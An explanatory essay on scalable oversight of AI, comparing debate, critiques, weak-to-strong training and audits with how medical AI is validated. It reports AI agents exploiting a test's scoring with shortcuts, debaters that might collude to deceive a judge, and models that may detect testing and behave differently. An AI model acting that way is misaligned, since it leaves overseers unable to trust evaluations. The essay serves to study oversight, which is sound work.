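Oversight methods are hard to test when nobody can judge the AI's answers, because nobody can tell whether the method worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the results.

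*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a medical example from Cotra. In the example, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. The experiment itself used exam questions and questions about long stories that participants had five minutes to read. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

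The experiment had only five participants per task, and the researchers left out one from each group who had done better unaided than the model. The model was also weak by today's standards, so people might add less to a current one.

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, so it can't directly test the oversight of a model that is better than everyone. Medicine sometimes can, because the patient's later diagnosis can be used instead of the experts' judgment. Researchers could test an oversight method by giving it to radiologists along with old scans and REDMOD's scores, then comparing the radiologists' decisions with what happened to the patients. The London study of arbitration did something similar for mammograms.

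### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks one. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Most doctors who use a chatbot are deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out is already a consultancy.

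*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debate and consultancy on hard reading comprehension questions. Human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. But the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't read in full, so debate may have helped mainly by revealing evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that without hidden text, debate had little or no benefit over letting the judge answer alone.

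*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a medical test of AI debate with human judges. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single copy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

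The single adviser's small average effect hides two large ones. The table combines the published counts.

| What the single adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges rejected wrong advice 37% of the time and right advice 16% of the time. By the override formula, judges with these rejection rates improve on an adviser that is right less than about 70% of the time and do worse than a more accurate one. If the adviser were right 95% of the time and the judges reacted the same way, they would be right about 82% of the time.

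An adviser that was right 70% of the time would also have matched debate's result. Debate's 10-point lead therefore depends on comparing it with an adviser that is wrong half the time. Such an adviser is a sensible stand-in for a deceptive model but a poor one for a good diagnostic tool. People might also learn to trust a better adviser more.

Debate also works only on things that people can argue about. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe a model that predicts the next word of a document. It may identify the most likely word without being able to explain all the patterns behind the prediction. If another word is easier to defend, training the model to win debates could reward it for choosing that word. They expect the same problem wherever pattern recognition outperforms explicit reasoning.

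REDMOD is such a case. A debater arguing for "no cancer" could point to a pancreas that looks normal. Its opponent would have only texture measurements that the judge could not interpret, so the judge would probably dismiss even correct flags.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence about very capable debaters. Judges became more accurate as their own general ability rose, while the debaters' general ability made little difference to how well they did. But the result assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and the researchers warn that advanced ones might cooperate to deceive the judge.

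### Critiques

Having one model look for flaws in another's answer takes fewer resources. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. AI critiques can also describe flaws that don't exist, so somebody still has to check them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone, and the judge only 12.5%. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

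The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. Where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution far less often once a critic had given an opinion. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, the judges' behaviour resembles that of the participants in the heart-sound experiment, who could reach the right answer by listening but abandoned it after seeing the AI's.

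Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A good objection to a program can include an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input to see an error they would have missed. A critic could do the same for a case note by pointing out that it ignores the patient's abdominal pain, but it has nothing similar to point to in a scan that looks normal.

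### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping that the strong model will outperform the weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced the approach as an analogy for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The strong models often did outperform the weaker ones, but they also copied some of their mistakes.

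An AI model trained on radiologists' labels can learn to avoid their random mistakes, but it is likely to copy the mistakes they make consistently. Suppose 1,000 scans show a faint but visible tumour, and tired radiologists miss a random 20% of them. The model sees 800 labels of "cancer" and 200 of "healthy" on scans that look alike. It can learn to call them all cancer, and so outperform the radiologists. Suppose another 1,000 scans contain tumours that no radiologist can see. These are all labelled "healthy", so the model learns to call such scans healthy.

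Theory supports this pessimism about systematic mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, training on biased labels generally doesn't lead to the right answer, however many labels there are. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that a student trained too long on the teacher's labels will overfit to them.

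A few true answers can help a lot. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels was right. The network learned from questions with known answers, then picked out the most trustworthy labels on new questions. In one test, a teacher that was right 43.1% of the time supervised a much larger student:

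| How the student was trained | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8% |
| On a random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% |
| On the labels the network trusted most | 80.9% |
| On true answers | 81.2% |

The network generalized to new sets of questions but did worse when the kind of task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

Medical software that succeeds on one dataset can fail on another, and so can other AI models. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student models to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Many did well on the dataset they were trained on and poorly on others. The researchers' remedy usually helped, but even with it, one student that beat its teacher by 0.33 points on the original dataset scored 2.61 points below the teacher on another.

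AI can now do some of this research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between a weak teacher and a student trained on true answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine AI agents closed 97% in five days for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, performance improved by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

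### Tests on clinical tasks

Few experiments have applied these methods to clinical work. In *BLUEmed* (2026), two AI "experts" argue about whether a clinical note contains an error, one citing WebMD and the other the Mayo Clinic, and an AI judge decides. *FindTheFlaws* includes medical questions with long answers in which experts marked the errors. Researchers can use it to check whether a judge rejected a wrong answer for the right reason, much as breast-screening researchers check whether an AI's mark is on the actual cancer.

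Vedadi and colleagues' study of g-AMIE came closer to ordinary care, but its supervisors were experienced doctors reviewing a case note they could understand. None of these experiments involves a signal that no doctor can see. Medicine's main contribution so far is therefore its experience with trials, audits and follow-up.

### Comparing outcomes instead of judging outputs

Randomised trials such as MASAI can compare two ways of working without anyone judging individual outputs. Scalable oversight experiments also compare methods by their average results, but score the methods on questions with known answers. A trial can also measure the consequences of using each method.

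A software company could do the same with AI agents that write code. It could randomly assign each project to one of two methods of supervision, then count the faults and security breaches that surface over the following year. It would not need to identify the faulty lines when the agents wrote them.

A trial can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. In the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites, better records didn't mean fewer treatment failures, and a trial of coding agents could have the same problem if it counted only how many changes reviewers approved. Trials also need to be large, since even MASAI's almost 106,000 women were only just enough to establish non-inferiority.

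### Spending true answers on random audits

The work on trust functions shows that a small set of true answers can teach a network which labels to trust. But because those answers came from existing question sets, they can't show how often a deployed system is wrong. Medicine's experience with selective verification suggests estimating that error rate by checking a random sample of the system's own outputs, including ones nobody found suspicious. A company that investigates only what its monitor flags will overestimate the monitor's sensitivity, just as a hospital would if it tested only flagged patients.

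*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) reports that oncologists found wrong recommendations and invented references even in the output of systems with high overall scores. The review took a lot of time, so the researchers suggest automated scoring with periodic audits by specialists. This would work well for invented references, which a specialist can look up, but not for errors that specialists can't recognise.

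### A stronger test instead of a second opinion

The eye-screening trial got past the limits of expert judgement by giving the graders better images than the AI had. Better information also helped judges in debate experiments. In Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, every judge, including the weak ones, did best when given the text itself rather than arguments about it.

AI developers should look for ways to make answers checkable before adding reviewers. They can run a program, repeat a calculation or put a mathematical proof through a proof checker. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* describes a proposal to judge answers by whether they survive attempts to refute them, rather than by whether they agree with a trusted source. In mathematics, this method let GPT-3.5, an old model, correctly evaluate the far stronger GPT-5.2.

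The proposal works only if the weaker side can recognise a refutation. In mathematics, one counterexample refutes a claim, but even a negative biopsy may not refute a REDMOD flag. Scalable oversight has an advantage over medicine here because many of its tasks allow an easy and decisive check.

### Measuring the reviewer

Hospitals and AI companies both tend to test the model and assume that the reviewer works. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether that oversight is working. For AI judges, Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring whether a critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge will verify what the critic says, before relying on the critic.

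Even expert reviewers can be inconsistent. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that advises primary care clinicians, by having physicians rate patient records for errors. Pairs of physicians scored 0.26 for agreement on whether an error was present, where 0 is no more agreement than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI graders agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other, scoring 0.28 and 0.31.

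Treatment errors fell by 12.7% according to the physicians, but by 19.1% and 21.5% according to the two AI graders. The AI graders may have been too generous to advice from another AI. The physicians' inconsistent ratings may also have hidden part of a real improvement.

Medicine adds a direct way to test reviewers. Schlicker and colleagues planted known errors in an AI's advice and counted how many the participants overrode. An AI company could plant faults in its agents' work and count how many its reviewers and monitors catch. The result would apply only to the kinds of faults the company had thought to plant.

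### Silence

The shortage of incident reports about medical AI doesn't show that the software is safe. Similarly, the lack of an objection from a critic, or agreement between two debaters, doesn't show that an answer is correct. *BLUEmed* skips the second round of argument if its two experts agree after the first. The judge then rules without seeing the original note. If both experts have overlooked the same error, the judge is unlikely to find it.

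How much we can learn from finding no errors depends on how thoroughly someone checked. If a random audit of 300 outputs finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, since a system with that rate would pass 5% of the time. If nobody has checked outputs against the truth, a lack of complaints puts no useful limit on the error rate.

### Testing medical AI beyond expert level

Several groups now want to test whether medical AI is better than any physician. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, report that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85% of a set of published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. Each case has a final diagnosis to score answers against, so software can score higher than the physicians it is compared with. But because someone eventually solved every case, the set can't show whether AI would recognise a disease that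 doctors never identified.

A supplement to the 2026 *Nature Medicine* comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises eight comparisons between AI and physicians. AI alone scored higher in all eight. In a trial of treatment decisions, physicians scored 35.7% alone and 43.0% with AI, while AI alone scored 43.7%. In a study of difficult diagnoses, physicians scored 44.4% alone and 51.7% with AI, while AI alone scored 59.1%. According to the supplement, these results don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

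It also lists nine newer benchmarks, at least six of which score answers against physicians' reports, ratings or criteria. One, SCT-Bench, tests judgments about how new information should change a diagnosis, and gives credit based on a panel of experts' answers. Such a test can reveal poor reasoning but, like any test scored against expert labels, can't measure performance beyond expert level.

Physicians' ratings are still useful for finding dangerous advice. In NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice, models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety was only moderately related to scores on other medical tests, so a model that does well on difficult diagnoses may still give harmful advice. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji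 and her colleagues think current benchmarks can't measure clinical ability, partly because they don't capture the complexity of real cases.

A test of ability beyond expert level would need answers that don't depend on what physicians thought at the time. One option is to give the AI old records up to a certain date, then score its predictions against diagnoses made over the following years. REDMOD's developers did this for one disease. A broader version would have to account for patients nobody tested and outcomes that treatment changed, and developers would have to keep the records out of the training data.

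### Where the comparison breaks down

REDMOD repeats one task, so after 10,000 scans its record is good evidence of how it will perform on the next scan from a similar patient. A general-purpose agent might fix a website in the morning and plan a chemistry experiment in the afternoon, and its record on websites is little evidence of how well it will plan the experiment. The failed transfers that Le and colleagues and Wen and colleagues found are small examples of this. The medical approach therefore fits best where agents do large amounts of similar work, such as routine coding or summarising documents.

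Most cancers eventually come to light, and a registry can record them. A subtle mistake in an AI's research might never surface, because nobody repeats the work. The nearest equivalent in medicine is withdrawing life support from a coma patient, since no one can then find out whether the patient would have recovered. Medicine has no good solution for that either. AI developers can run the same agent on the same task a thousand times in a simulation, an advantage hospitals don't have with patients.

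Rare disasters are a harder problem. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without one. For a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million. Those tasks also have to resemble the ones the agent will do later. A trial of a medical device can stop once a few patients have been harmed, and the harm is limited to the people in the trial. A developer can't responsibly measure an agent's failure rate by waiting for failures if a single one could shut down a power grid.

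REDMOD gives a scan the same score whether it comes from a trial or a clinic, but a more capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Its trial results might then not show how it behaves in actual use. Bowman and colleagues therefore count models that deliberately mislead people among the cases that scalable oversight has to handle.

We already have clear evidence that AI agents will exploit a test. Wen and colleagues hid the true labels from their agents but let them submit predictions and see their scores. On mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they worked out which model had written each solution and how often that model was right. Both tricks raised the score without solving the problem the researchers cared about. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about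 ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Medical software also learns shortcuts, but only by accident during training, whereas these agents searched for them. Some of medicine's precautions still help, such as having an outside body hold the results, as in the eye-screening trial. Random audits also help if the auditors choose the cases after the agent has finished, because the agent can't know in advance which real work they will examine.

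But an agent that rarely misbehaves would be hard to catch this way. If it did something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, it would do about 100 harmful things in a million tasks. An audit of 10,000 of those tasks would have a 37% chance of finding none of the harmful ones.

### Drugs that nobody fully understands

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials have shown that it helps. Similar evidence of benefit to patients could justify using a REDMOD score that no radiologist can interpret.

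Hospitals use most medical AI without the randomised trial evidence that is supposed to make up for not knowing how it works. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 6 Medicine* (2026) reports that the FDA authorised 258 AI devices in 2025, mostly by routes that don't require new clinical trials. Of the devices that had clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from a randomised trial.

The bargain also assumes that the product stays the same. A lithium tablet is chemically identical to the one in the trial, whereas an update can change software overnight. Testing REDMOD on stored scans could reveal a bad update, but no set of stored cases covers everything people will ask a general-purpose language model to do.

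Unlike a drug, an AI system might be able to detect when it is in a trial. If it can, good trial results are weaker evidence of what it will do afterwards, and knowing how it works becomes more valuable. *Trust Functions* shows that a model's internal activity can be used to identify which of its answers are wrong, at least on tasks similar to those with known answers. That is well short of understanding the model, and nobody has shown that the method would expose a model that was trying to hide something. For now, it is reasonable to use a locked program without understanding how it works if it does one task and has good trial results. The case for doing so is much weaker with a general agent that keeps changing, does unfamiliar work and could cause irreversible harm.
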